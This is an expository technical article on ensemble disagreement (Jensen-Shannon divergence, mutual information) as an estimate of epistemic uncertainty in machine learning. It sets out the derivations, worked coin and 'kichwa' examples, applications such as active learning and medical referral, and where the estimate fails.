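# Jensen-Shannon divergence among ensemble members as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and where it fails

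## What it means for a model to be uncertain

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far several probability distributions lie from their average. In machine learning, researchers often apply it to the predictions of an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. A large value means that their predictions for an input differ widely. Many researchers take this disagreement as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and use it to decide which predictions to trust. The estimate is easy to compute once the models are trained. Its main weakness is that the models can make similar predictions about something that none of them has learned.

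*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares two questions whose possible answers are "head" and "tail": how a fair coin will land, and what the Swahili word "kichwa" means. A classifier that knows no Swahili gives each answer a probability of 0.5 on both questions. That is the best prediction anyone could make for the coin, but for the word it reflects only a gap in the training data, since a dictionary would show that "kichwa" means "head".

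If the classifier must answer at once, the difference between not knowing a Swahili word and not knowing how a coin will land doesn't matter, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge. It matters when the classifier can do something other than guess. Suppose a right answer pays one euro, so that a guess is worth 50 cents in either case, and checking a dictionary costs 10 cents. The dictionary raises the expected payoff to 90 cents for the word but wastes 10 cents for the coin. Deferring to a person also helps only with the word, since a Swahili speaker can translate it but nobody can predict the toss. Similarly, collecting a few thousand translated words would probably resolve the uncertainty about the word, while a few thousand more tosses would leave the next one as uncertain as before.

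Uncertainty like the coin's, which would remain even if the learner knew the true label probabilities, is called aleatoric, and uncertainty like the word's is called epistemic. The boundary between them is less firm than the example suggests. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the usual numerical split "a modeling convention".

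### Putting numbers on it

Every input has true label probabilities, the proportions in which the labels would occur among all cases that look the same to the model. For the coin they are 0.5 and 0.5, and for the word they are 1 and 0. A prediction is a guess at these numbers. The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label that occurred. Its unit is the nat, and one bit equals 0.693 nats. With two labels, a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats whichever label occurs. Predicting a label with probability 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 nats if that label occurs and 2.303 nats if it doesn't.

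Entropy is the average log loss of a distribution when that same distribution is the truth:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), summed over the labels y.

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325, and a coin with two heads has none. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution, q, when another, p, is true:

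KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)].

If a coin lands heads nine times in ten, predicting 0.5 gives an average log loss of 0.693 nats per toss. Predicting 0.9 gives 0.325, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.368 nats. The order of the two distributions matters, because predicting 0.9 for a fair coin gives an average loss 0.511 nats higher than predicting 0.5.

A learner does not know the true probabilities and must weigh candidates for them. The posterior is the probability distribution over model parameters after seeing the training data. Suppose the only parameter is the meaning of "kichwa", which is either "head" or "tail" with even odds, and an informant who is right nine times in ten answers "head". The posterior now puts 0.9 on "head", and its entropy has dropped from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. The answer "tail" would have produced the same drop, so the expected drop before the informant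 answers is 0.368 nats. This expected drop is the mutual information between the informant's answer and the word's meaning. If the learner already knows that a coin is fair, the next toss carries no information about the coin.

The exact posterior of a large neural network can't be computed, so an ensemble serves as a rough substitute. An ensemble consists of M models, called members, each of which gives its own probability distribution over the labels. The pooled prediction is the plain average of these distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the members' disagreement as the average KL divergence from each member's prediction to the pooled prediction. With two members, it is zero when both give a coin toss 50/50 odds, and large when they confidently predict different labels.

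| Input | Member A, probability of "head" | Member B, probability of "head" | Pooled prediction | Entropy of pooled prediction | Disagreement | Actual epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| "Kichwa" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.693 |

The pooled predictions for the two inputs are the same, and so are their entropies, so only the disagreement among members distinguishes the inputs. But the disagreement underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A word's meaning is not random, so all 0.693 nats of uncertainty about "kichwa" are epistemic. The disagreement captures little more than half of them because each member's own prediction is already uncertain.

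Ignorance can also remain after any amount of training. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two gaps: the one between the model that a learner picks and the best model in its class, and the one between that best model and the truth. More data closes the first gap but not the second. For example, a coin might land heads with probability 0.9 on odd-numbered tosses and 0.1 on even-numbered ones, while the model class allows only one fixed probability for every toss. The best model in this class always predicts 0.5. Its excess loss, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds the lowest that any predictor could reach from the same inputs, is 0.368 nats. This situation, in which no model in the chosen class matches the true label probabilities, is called misspecification.

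### Where the measure came from

The idea of scoring an observation by the information it is expected to provide is older than machine learning. In 1956 the statistician Lindley used Shannon's theory of communication to define the information an experiment provides, given a prior distribution over the parameters that represents what the experimenter already knew. Lindley applied this measure to the design of experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Mutual information suits that aim because it can be calculated from probabilities alone, without specifying payoffs.

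Jensen-Shannon divergence comes from information theory, where Lin's *Divergence Measures Based on the Shannon Entropy* (1991) defined it for any number of distributions, with optional weights. KL divergence alone is awkward for comparing models because it becomes infinite when one distribution assigns zero probability to a label that the other allows. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average, which gives some probability to every label that has nonzero probability under any member.

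Two 1992 papers applied expected information to machine learning. MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* derived three criteria by which a learner can choose its own data points, depending on what the information should be about. All three assume that the truth is in the learner's set of hypotheses, "which may prove to be their main weakness". For the coin with the odd and even tosses, a learner restricted to one fixed probability would, after enough tosses, be almost sure of 0.5, and its expected information gain from another toss would be close to zero.

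The other paper, *Query by Committee* by Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, replaced the calculation with a vote. They trained a committee of models on the same examples, then asked for the label of an input that half the committee classed as positive and half as negative. In their simplest case, a guessing game, the learner must locate a threshold between 0 and 1, and each query returns only "higher" or "lower". Once the learner has narrowed the threshold to an interval of length 0.1, a query at a random point yields 0.05 nats of information on average, because most such queries miss the interval. A query that cuts the interval in half yields one bit, or 0.693 nats, the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. Querying where a large committee splits evenly comes close to that cut without having to compute its location. For this game and for a simple linear classifier, they found that the error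 falls exponentially with the number of queries, whereas with random examples it falls more slowly, as an inverse power law.

Those results assume that the labels have no noise and that the models can reproduce the target exactly. Under these assumptions, a split vote can only come from ignorance. When labels are noisy, the vote can split as easily over a random outcome, such as a coin toss, as over something the models could learn but haven't, such as the meaning of a Swahili word.

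*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) rewrites Lindley's goal, the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior, in a form that is easier to compute. Computing the drop directly is hard because a posterior may have very many dimensions, and the learner would have to update it for every candidate input and every possible label. The same quantity equals the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which requires only probabilities over labels. With an ensemble in place of the posterior, this difference is the disagreement among the members. It is high where the average is undecided but the individual models are confident. The method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

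"Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning" compares BALD with eight other ways of choosing data, on three artificial datasets and a range of real ones. One artificial dataset had a block of points with random labels on the boundary between the classes. Picking the input with the most uncertain prediction worked badly there, because that method doesn't use the model's estimate of the noise. Query by committee, which counts the members' votes but not their confidence, also did badly. Across all the classification experiments, the other methods on average needed more labelled points than BALD to reach the same accuracy. The closest one needed a median of only 1.4 more, but it also had access to the test inputs and took much more computing time.

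Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, whose posteriors can be approximated well. For neural networks, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced a practical method, which it presented as non-Bayesian. The method trains several networks, five by default, on the same data from different random starting points and averages their predicted probabilities. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using five networks instead of one reduced the error rate from 22.2 to 19.1 per cent.

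They also trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then showed it letters. The entropy of the pooled prediction on the letters rose as they added members, which is desirable because letters belong to none of the ten classes. The members also disagreed more on images that looked less like the digits. (Their definition of disagreement sums the members' KL divergences instead of averaging them, so five members produce five times the figure used here.) The members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, even though it was as far outside the ensemble's task as any other letter.

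Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard for the quality of uncertainty estimates, but also among the most computationally demanding methods. They also distinguish the method that produces a set of predictions from the measure that summarises it, two things the literature often conflates. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network, also produces a set of predictions, and the same formula applies to it. A poor estimate may therefore result from the members' predictions rather than from the divergence.

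### What people use it for

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the standard reading but still describes ensembles as "the field's deployed epistemic estimator". The original use of ensemble disagreement is choosing which data to label. When unlabelled images are plentiful and experts have little time, the learner ranks the images by disagreement and sends the highest-ranked ones to the experts.

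Ensemble disagreement can also flag inputs that the model should not handle alone. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) uses the mutual information of an ensemble to detect out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything in the training data, on the reasoning that members diverge where they have seen too little. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to tell benign from malignant nodules. Their system passes an image to a radiologist if the mutual information exceeds a threshold, or if the pooled probability of malignancy falls in a middle range. On the dataset that supplied the training images, it referred 31 per cent of cases to the radiologist and wrongly suggested no biopsy for 14 of 3,574 malignant images. With the same thresholds, it referred 84 per cent of cases from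 another dataset.

That rise was in the right direction, since the networks were also much worse at telling the two kinds of nodule apart on the new images, but it left the system with little to do. Within the original dataset, two other scores ranked the likely errors better than mutual information did, one of them based on the highest predicted probability. This can happen because a classifier also makes mistakes on truly ambiguous images, where the members of a good ensemble agree on a probability close to 0.5.

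Disagreement among ensemble members can also guide exploration when a machine has to gather its own experience. Cohn's *Neural Network Exploration Using Optimal Experiment Design*, from the early 1990s, applied a related idea to problems such as learning how a robot arm moves. Cohn argued that when actions take a lot of time or effort and computation takes little, the robot should choose the movements it expects to learn the most from. With an ensemble, a simple way to do this is to try the actions whose results the members predict differently.

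Many planners choose actions by simulating their consequences in a learned model of the environment, but these simulations are unreliable in situations the training data didn't cover. A planner that uses several learned models can stop a simulated path where their predictions diverge. False agreement is especially harmful here because the planner searches for the path with the highest predicted score, and that score is often highest where all the models overestimate it.

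## Why mutual information equals the average divergence from the mean prediction

Disagreement is an average of KL divergences, and mutual information is an expected drop in uncertainty, but a few lines of algebra show that they are equal. This equality holds however good or bad the models are, but interpreting the value as epistemic uncertainty requires assumptions about their quality.

### From parameters to predictions

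The derivation starts with a full posterior rather than an ensemble. Let D be the training data, x an input, Y its unknown label and θ the model's parameters. Each value of θ gives a prediction p_θ, which assigns a probability to every label. A learner that doesn't know θ averages these predictions, weighting each value of θ by its posterior probability. The result is the mean prediction:

p̄(y) = E[p_θ(y)], where E is the average over the posterior.

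The mutual information I(Y; θ | x, D) is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label when the learner finds out θ. Beforehand, the learner's prediction is p̄, with entropy H(p̄). Afterwards it is p_θ, with entropy H(p_θ). The learner can't know in advance which θ will turn out to be true, so the expected drop is

I(Y; θ | x, D) = H(p̄) − E[H(p_θ)].

The next step rewrites the entropy of the mean prediction. Its definition contains p̄(y) twice, and the average that p̄(y) stands for can take the place of the first one:

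H(p̄) = −Σ p̄(y) ln p̄(y) = −Σ E[p_θ(y)] ln p̄(y) = E[−Σ p_θ(y) ln p̄(y)].

The average can move to the front because ln p̄(y) is the same for every θ. The bracket now holds the expected log loss of a learner that predicts p̄ when θ is true. A learner that knows θ has an expected log loss of H(p_θ). Subtracting the second from the first gives

I(Y; θ | x, D) = E[Σ p_θ(y) ln p_θ(y) − Σ p_θ(y) ln p̄(y)]
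= E[Σ p_θ(y) ln (p_θ(y)/p̄(y))]
= E[KL(p_θ‖p̄)].

The mutual information is therefore the extra log loss that the learner should expect from not knowing θ. *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) extends this idea to any loss function by defining epistemic uncertainty as the lowest expected loss a learner can reach from the data, minus the lowest it could reach if it knew the parameters. With log loss, the difference is the mutual information, averaged over inputs and training sets. The definition depends on the learning problem and not on the training algorithm.

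The mean is also the best single prediction that the learner can make. For any other prediction q, the same rewriting gives

E[KL(p_θ‖q)] = E[KL(p_θ‖p̄)] + KL(p̄‖q).

Suppose θ has two equally likely values, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Predicting 0.5 for heads gives an average log loss 0.368 nats higher than predicting with θ known. Predicting 0.7 gives an average log loss 0.455 nats higher, and the additional 0.087 is the KL divergence from 0.5 to 0.7.

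### Replacing the posterior with M members

An ensemble has M members of equal weight where the learner above had a posterior. The algebra is the same, with 1/M as the weight of each prediction:

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m) = (1/M) Σ KL(p_m‖p̄), summed over the members m.

Here p_m is member m's prediction and p̄ is the pooled prediction. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies the right-hand side as the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

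This equation holds exactly when the mutual information is between the label and the member's index. If someone picks a member at random, draws a label from its prediction and reveals only the label, the disagreement is the average amount of information the label gives about which member they picked. This is true of any set of distributions, whether they come from trained networks, untrained networks or people's guesses.

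*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) distinguishes the disagreement of an ensemble from the mutual information between the label and the parameters. The disagreement estimates this mutual information only if the members are samples from the posterior. With independent samples, the average prediction and the average entropy both approach their posterior values as M grows, although the estimate tends to be low when there are few members. If the members come from another distribution, adding more of them makes the estimate more stable but doesn't bring it closer to the right value.

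### Three pairs of members

Two labels and two members are enough to show what the formula responds to.

| Members' probabilities of "head" | Entropy of pooled prediction | Mean member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

For the first pair, from the "kichwa" example, the KL divergence from either member to the pooled prediction is 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, which matches the difference between the two entropies.

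The pair at 0.5 has the same pooled prediction, but each member's prediction already has as much entropy as the pooled one. Two models that have learned that a coin is fair would produce this row, and so would two models that were never trained on the word "kichwa". The formula uses only the predictions, so it can't distinguish these cases.

Errors are harder to detect when both members assign 0.99 to the same answer, because the pooled entropy is low as well as the disagreement. Low values are appropriate if that answer is right. But if the correct answer is "tail", both members are confidently wrong, with a log loss of 4.605 nats, and a user can't detect the error from either the entropy or the disagreement.

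Disagreement also differs from the benefit of averaging. Pooling raises the entropy above the members' average entropy by exactly the disagreement, but it lowers the log loss by a different amount. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) calls this amount the spread. With members at 0.9 and 0.1, the members' average log loss is 1.204 nats whichever label occurs, and the pooled prediction's is 0.693. The spread is therefore 0.511 nats, while the disagreement is 0.368. The spread compares the pooled prediction with a member picked at random, whereas the disagreement compares it with knowing which member is right.

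### Bounds and an approximation

Disagreement is never negative, because no KL divergence is. The proof uses the fact that ln t is at most t − 1, with equality only when t = 1:

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)] ≤ Σ p(y) [q(y)/p(y) − 1] ≤ 0.

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Disagreement is therefore zero only if every member's prediction equals the pooled prediction, so all members make the same prediction.

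The Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most ln K for K labels and at most ln M for M members. The first limit holds because the divergence equals the pooled entropy, which is at most ln K, minus the members' average entropy, which is never negative. The second holds because the pooled prediction gives each label at least 1/M of the probability that any one member gives it. The ratio p_m(y)/p̄(y) is therefore at most M, so each member's KL divergence from the pooled prediction is at most ln M, and so is the average.

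When an ensemble has fewer members than labels, the number of members limits the divergence. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so ln K is 6.908 nats, but the divergence among five members can't exceed ln 5, or 1.609, which they reach when each is certain of a different label. With two labels, no ensemble can exceed 0.693 nats, and five members can't reach that because they can't split evenly. Their maximum is 0.673, when three are certain of one label and two of the other. A threshold chosen for one ensemble may therefore be unreachable for another.

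When the predictions are close together, a simpler formula is nearly right. Write each member's probability for a label as the pooled probability plus a small deviation, and expand the entropy around the pooled prediction. The terms that are linear in the deviations average to zero, because deviations from a mean always do. The squared terms remain:

disagreement ≈ ½ Σ Var[p(y)] / p̄(y), summed over the labels y,

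where Var[p(y)] is the variance among the members' probabilities for label y. For members at 0.45 and 0.55, the variance is 0.0025 for each label and the approximation gives 0.005 nats, which is also the exact value to three decimal places. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 0.320 instead of 0.368.

Dividing by the mean gives more weight to differences between probabilities near zero or one. Members at 0.01 and 0.11 are as far apart as members at 0.45 and 0.55, but the first pair's disagreement is 0.026 nats, about five times the second pair's. This is reasonable for a measure based on log loss, since 1% and 11% are very different claims about a rare event.

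Some researchers instead use the plain sum of the variances, which is 0.005 for both of these pairs. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) shows that this sum has the same structure as disagreement. If surprise at a label is measured by 1 − p instead of −ln p, the entropy of the pooled prediction minus the mean member entropy is exactly the sum of the variances.

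### The case for reading it as epistemic uncertainty

Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalising the split of total uncertainty into mean member entropy and mutual information, and Smith and Gal (2018) with popularising it. In the simplest argument for the split, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that no epistemic uncertainty is left once a network's weights are fixed, so the entropy of its prediction must be aleatoric. Averaging this entropy over the posterior estimates the aleatoric part of the total, and the remainder, the mutual information, is epistemic.

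Another argument is that mutual information is symmetric, so the label would reveal as much about θ as θ would reveal about the label. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) describes mutual information as the information about the true parameters that one more data point would provide, given the data already seen. Active learning uses it in this direction. According to *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019), learning the true label of a high-scoring input would inform the learner about the true parameters.

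For example, let θ have two equally likely values, which give "head" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Seeing the label "head" raises the posterior probability of the first value from 0.5 to 0.9. The learner gains 0.368 nats about θ from a label, as much as it gained about "kichwa" from the informant's answer.

Suppose the learner then sees more labels for the same input. After one head, the mean prediction is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the mutual information falls to 0.146 nats. A second head reduces it to 0.021 nats, but a tail cancels the first head and returns it to 0.368. The expected value after two labels is 0.083 nats. The average entropy of the two individual predictions stays at 0.325 nats. These results match how the two kinds of uncertainty should behave, since more labels should reduce epistemic uncertainty on average and leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

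Models with continuous parameters follow a general law, which Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove as Theorem 3.1 and use to justify an estimator built from resampled training sets. For n training examples and K labels, it gives

I(Y; θ | x, D) = (1/2n) Σ σ_k² / p_k(x; θ₀) + o_p(1/n), summed over the labels k.

Here θ₀ is the true value of the parameters, and p_k(x; θ₀) is the probability it gives to label k. The last term becomes negligible compared with 1/n as the data grow. The numerator is

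σ_k² = (∂p_k/∂θ)ᵀ F⁻¹ (∂p_k/∂θ), evaluated at θ₀,

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how sharply one training example distinguishes θ₀ from nearby values. The derivatives measure how far the prediction for x moves when the parameters change. An input therefore has high mutual information if its prediction depends on parameters that the data have not pinned down.

The proof begins with the variance approximation above. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a classical result about posteriors, then shows that the posterior approaches a normal distribution whose variance is F⁻¹/n. The variance of each predicted probability therefore approaches σ_k²/n, its mean approaches p_k(x; θ₀), and the error of the approximation shrinks faster than 1/n. The theorem requires the following:

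- The training examples are independent draws from a distribution that the model reproduces exactly at θ₀, a point inside an open set of possible parameters.
- The model's probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 and vary smoothly with the parameters near θ₀, and F is finite and invertible.
- The prior has a continuous, positive density around θ₀.
- The parameters are identifiable: enough data can distinguish θ₀ from every value that is not close to it.
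- The posterior deviations of the prediction from its true value, multiplied by √n, have bounded moments of an order slightly above three.

For a coin with an unknown bias, the variance σ² is p(1 − p) for both labels, so the sum is 1 whatever the bias. The mutual information is therefore about 1/(2n), or 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000. For a model with d parameters, the mutual information averages about d/(2n) over inputs like those in the training data, because the terms in the sum are the ones that make up the Fisher matrix. This agrees with Xu and Raginsky's upper bound for log loss, which scales as d/n.

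The same average shows that deep learning is far from meeting these conditions. Jain and Bates fine-tuned a language model with 14.5 million parameters on 120,000 news articles in four categories. For these numbers, d/(2n) is about 60 nats, although no measure of disagreement over four labels can exceed 1.386 nats. They acknowledge that both correct specification and identifiability look tenuous for deep networks. Their theorem is good evidence that mutual information is the right quantity to estimate when a simple model has plenty of data, but it can't show that an ensemble of large networks estimates it accurately.

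A failure of identifiability is harmful when two parameter values give the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions on the input in question. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, is harmless because it changes the parameters but none of the predictions, so it adds nothing to the mutual information.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* builds such a case from two kinds of input. All the training data are of the first kind, whose labels are fair coin tosses. A hidden bit determines whether inputs of the second kind have the label 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The mutual information for an input of the second kind remains 0.368 nats however many examples of the first kind the learner sees. Labels for inputs of the second kind would reduce it to 0.146 after one label and an expected 0.083 after two, by the same calculation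 as before. The paper concludes that epistemic uncertainty can't be defined as the part that more training data would remove. The other two arguments still hold, because knowing the bit would remove the uncertainty and a label for an input of the second kind would be informative.

### What an ensemble adds to the assumptions

These arguments apply to an exact posterior over a model class that contains the true model. They extend to an ensemble's disagreement only if its members are sound posterior samples, the class contains the true model, and each member's prediction expresses a single hypothesis. Wimmer and colleagues question whether mutual information is a suitable measure even under these conditions, but most practical failures come from violating one of them.

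Networks trained from different random starting points are generally not posterior samples. Their differences come from the training procedure, and their number and variety need not match the hypotheses that the data leave open. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that, for linear models with more parameters than training examples, the variance of the ensemble's predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of the initial weights, which the programmer chooses. Doubling the scale quadruples the variance, although the data and the posterior are unchanged. Members can also be too alike, for instance if they share most of their training or learned the same mistakes from the same text, and their agreement then reflects their common origin as much as the evidence.

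A model class that doesn't contain the true model causes a different error, even with perfect posterior samples. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the example of linear models applied to a highly non-linear problem. The ensemble counts the error that all its members share as aleatoric uncertainty, because that error shows up in each member's entropy. Simeone and Romano therefore require both the prior and the model class to be well specified before they treat mutual information as a meaningful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

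For the coin that favours heads on odd-numbered tosses and tails on even-numbered ones, a learner restricted to one fixed probability still has an excess loss of 0.368 nats after 1,000 tosses. Samples from its posterior disagree by only about 0.0005, the same as for a fair coin. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a posterior can concentrate around the best available model at the usual rate even when that model is wrong. Disagreement that shrinks with more data is therefore no evidence that the model class contains the truth. *JUCAL* adds that the discrepancy disappears if the models are expressive enough. That is correct for this kind of error, but disagreement doesn't show whether the models are expressive enough.

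The last condition fails when members make hedged predictions, each of which already averages over several possible answers. Let J be the index of a member, and let each member average over its own share of the posterior. The chain rule for mutual information then divides the total in two:

I(Y; θ | x, D) = I(Y; J | x, D) + I(Y; θ | J, x, D).

The first term on the right is the disagreement among the members. The second is the disagreement among the hypotheses inside each member, which the ensemble's formula leaves out because it is already part of the members' entropy. If one member weights the two equally likely hypotheses at 0.9 and 0.1 three to one, and the other weights them one to three, the members predict 0.7 and 0.3. Their disagreement is 0.082 nats, and the remaining 0.286 nats, which is disagreement within the members, counts as aleatoric.

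Better training can make this worse. In the problem with the hidden bit, a learner that can't observe the bit minimises its expected log loss by predicting 0.5. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* shows that, with enough training, networks that learn from many such problems all come to predict 0.5. Their disagreement is then close to zero, whereas a large ensemble of posterior samples, each predicting either 0.9 or 0.1, would disagree by about 0.368 nats.

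## Choosing how the ensemble members differ

Disagreement among ensemble members reflects only what varies in their training. If they all learn from the same ten coin tosses, their disagreement can't show how a different ten tosses would have changed their predictions. There are six common ways to make M members, and they require very different amounts of compute.

| Method | What varies | What stays the same | Cost |
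|---|---|---|---|
| New random seeds | Initial weights, order of the data | Data, architecture, training settings | M times one model's training, storage and prediction |
| Resampled or reweighted data | Weight of each training example, usually the seed too | The set of examples, architecture | The same |
| Randomised prior functions | A frozen random network inside each member, usually the seed and data weights too | Architecture, the distribution of frozen networks | The same, plus running the frozen networks |
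| Dropout at prediction time | Which units are off | One set of trained weights | One training run, M predictions |
| Laplace approximation | Random shifts of the trained weights | The solution they surround | One training run, a curvature calculation, M predictions |
| Separate heads on a shared trunk | The last layers | All earlier layers | Little more than one model |

### New random seeds

An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. A large network can usually fit its data in many ways, and different seeds lead to different fits. How much the members disagree therefore depends partly on choices that carry no evidence about the labels. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) gives the random initialisation, the optimiser and the optimiser's settings as examples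 of such choices.

If training has only one solution, changing the seed has no effect. Suppose a model's only parameter is the probability that a coin lands heads, and the data are seven heads in ten tosses. Training ends at 0.7 from any starting point, so the disagreement is zero. Yet ten tosses don't settle the coin's bias. For a learner that began by treating every bias as equally likely, the mutual information between the bias and the next toss is still 0.040 nats. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) mentions the general case: if the training problem is convex in the weights, all members reach the same weights and show no uncertainty. (Strictly, the problem must also have a single minimum.)

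Members can also differ in architecture. This may expose errors specific to one design, but it takes the ensemble further from the Bayesian derivation, because the members no longer share a parameter space. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) applies the Jensen-Shannon formula to such an ensemble and calls the result "between-detector disagreement", on the grounds that independently trained architectures are not posterior samples.

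Memory is the main obstacle for large models. Five copies of a ten-billion-parameter network take up 100 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* calls it unrealistic to hold more than a few sets of weights in memory at that scale.

### Resampled or reweighted data

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample from the same source. The classic version draws n examples with replacement from the n available, which leaves out about 37 per cent of a large dataset each time. Another version keeps every example but gives each a random weight. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution in which all sets of positive weights with the same total are equally likely.

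For the coin, the estimates with a large number of members can be worked out exactly:

| Data | Disagreement, new seeds | Disagreement, reweighted data | Mutual information, all biases equally likely at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| 10 heads in 10 tosses | 0 | 0 | 0.035 |

Reweighting comes close to the exact value after seven heads. It fails after ten heads in a row because every reweighted dataset contains only heads, so all members predict heads with certainty.

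*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes the same failure in reinforcement learning. If the agent has not yet received a reward, every resampled history contains only zero rewards. The members may then all predict zero everywhere, even in situations the agent has never encountered, and their agreement gives it no reason to explore those situations.

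### How much comes from the seed and how much from the data

Jain and Bates use reweighting to estimate mutual information and to find out which part of it an ordinary ensemble captures. Their bootstrap estimator has four steps:

1. Draw a Dirichlet weight ξᵢ for each training example.
2. Train a model to maximise Σ ξᵢ ln p(Yᵢ | Xᵢ; θ), the weighted log probability of the training labels.
3. Repeat until there are B models.
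4. Compute the disagreement among their predictions.

They prove in Theorem 3.2 that the ratio of the true mutual information to this estimate approaches 1 as the data grow. This happens because the best-fitting parameters under reweighting and the posterior both approach normal distributions with variance F⁻¹/n, so reweighting moves the parameters about as much as the posterior varies. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, 100 reweighted fits gave nearly the same curve of epistemic uncertainty as 100 posterior samples. The theorem needs the conditions of their earlier result and some others, chiefly that enough data single out one best set of parameters and that training comes very close to it.

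A neural network's prediction depends on the seed as well as the data. Let p_bs be the prediction of a model trained on reweighted dataset b with seed s, and let q_b be the average prediction over seeds for that dataset. The estimate then splits into two parts:

- resampling part = H(average of q_b over datasets) − average of H(q_b)
- seed part = average over datasets of [H(q_b) − average of H(p_bs) over seeds]

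Suppose two seeds give "head" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one reweighted dataset, and 0.5 and 0.1 on another. The averages for the two datasets are 0.7 and 0.3, so the resampling part is 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats. The seed part is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats. The disagreement among all four models is their sum, 0.184 nats. An ordinary ensemble trains every member on the original data, so its disagreement corresponds only to the seed part.

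To compare the parts, Jain and Bates trained B networks on the original data and another B on each of B reweighted datasets. With B = 10, this takes 110 networks per task. They chose four tasks:

- **CIFAR-10:** 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with networks trained from scratch.
- **ImageNet:** 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, also with networks trained from scratch. Here B was only 4, to save computing time.
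- **ISIC:** 900 images of benign and malignant skin lesions. A fixed pretrained network turned each image into 2,048 numbers, and the members were small networks trained on those numbers.
- **AG News:** the news articles mentioned earlier, with members fine-tuned from a small pretrained language model.

For each task, they fitted lines through the origin to one point per test input. The slopes compare the average sizes of the quantities, and the rank correlation shows whether the ordinary ensemble and the seed part rank the inputs in the same order.

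| Task | Resampling part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part | Rank correlation of ordinary ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

The seed part was larger in every task, and the disagreement in ordinary ensembles was close to it. Combining the slopes puts an ordinary ensemble's disagreement at roughly 54 to 78 per cent of the full bootstrap estimate. The true resampling part is probably smaller than the table's figures, because an average over a few seeds still contains some seed noise, which the calculation counts as an effect of resampling. When predictions are close together, this adds about 1/B to the ratio, or 0.25 for ImageNet and 0.1 for the other tasks.

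Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of an estimator that is correct in the limit. They suggest that enlarging the ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A bigger ensemble does make the pooled prediction less dependent on any one seed, but it adds no information about the labels, and the disagreement among its members doesn't shrink as more are added.

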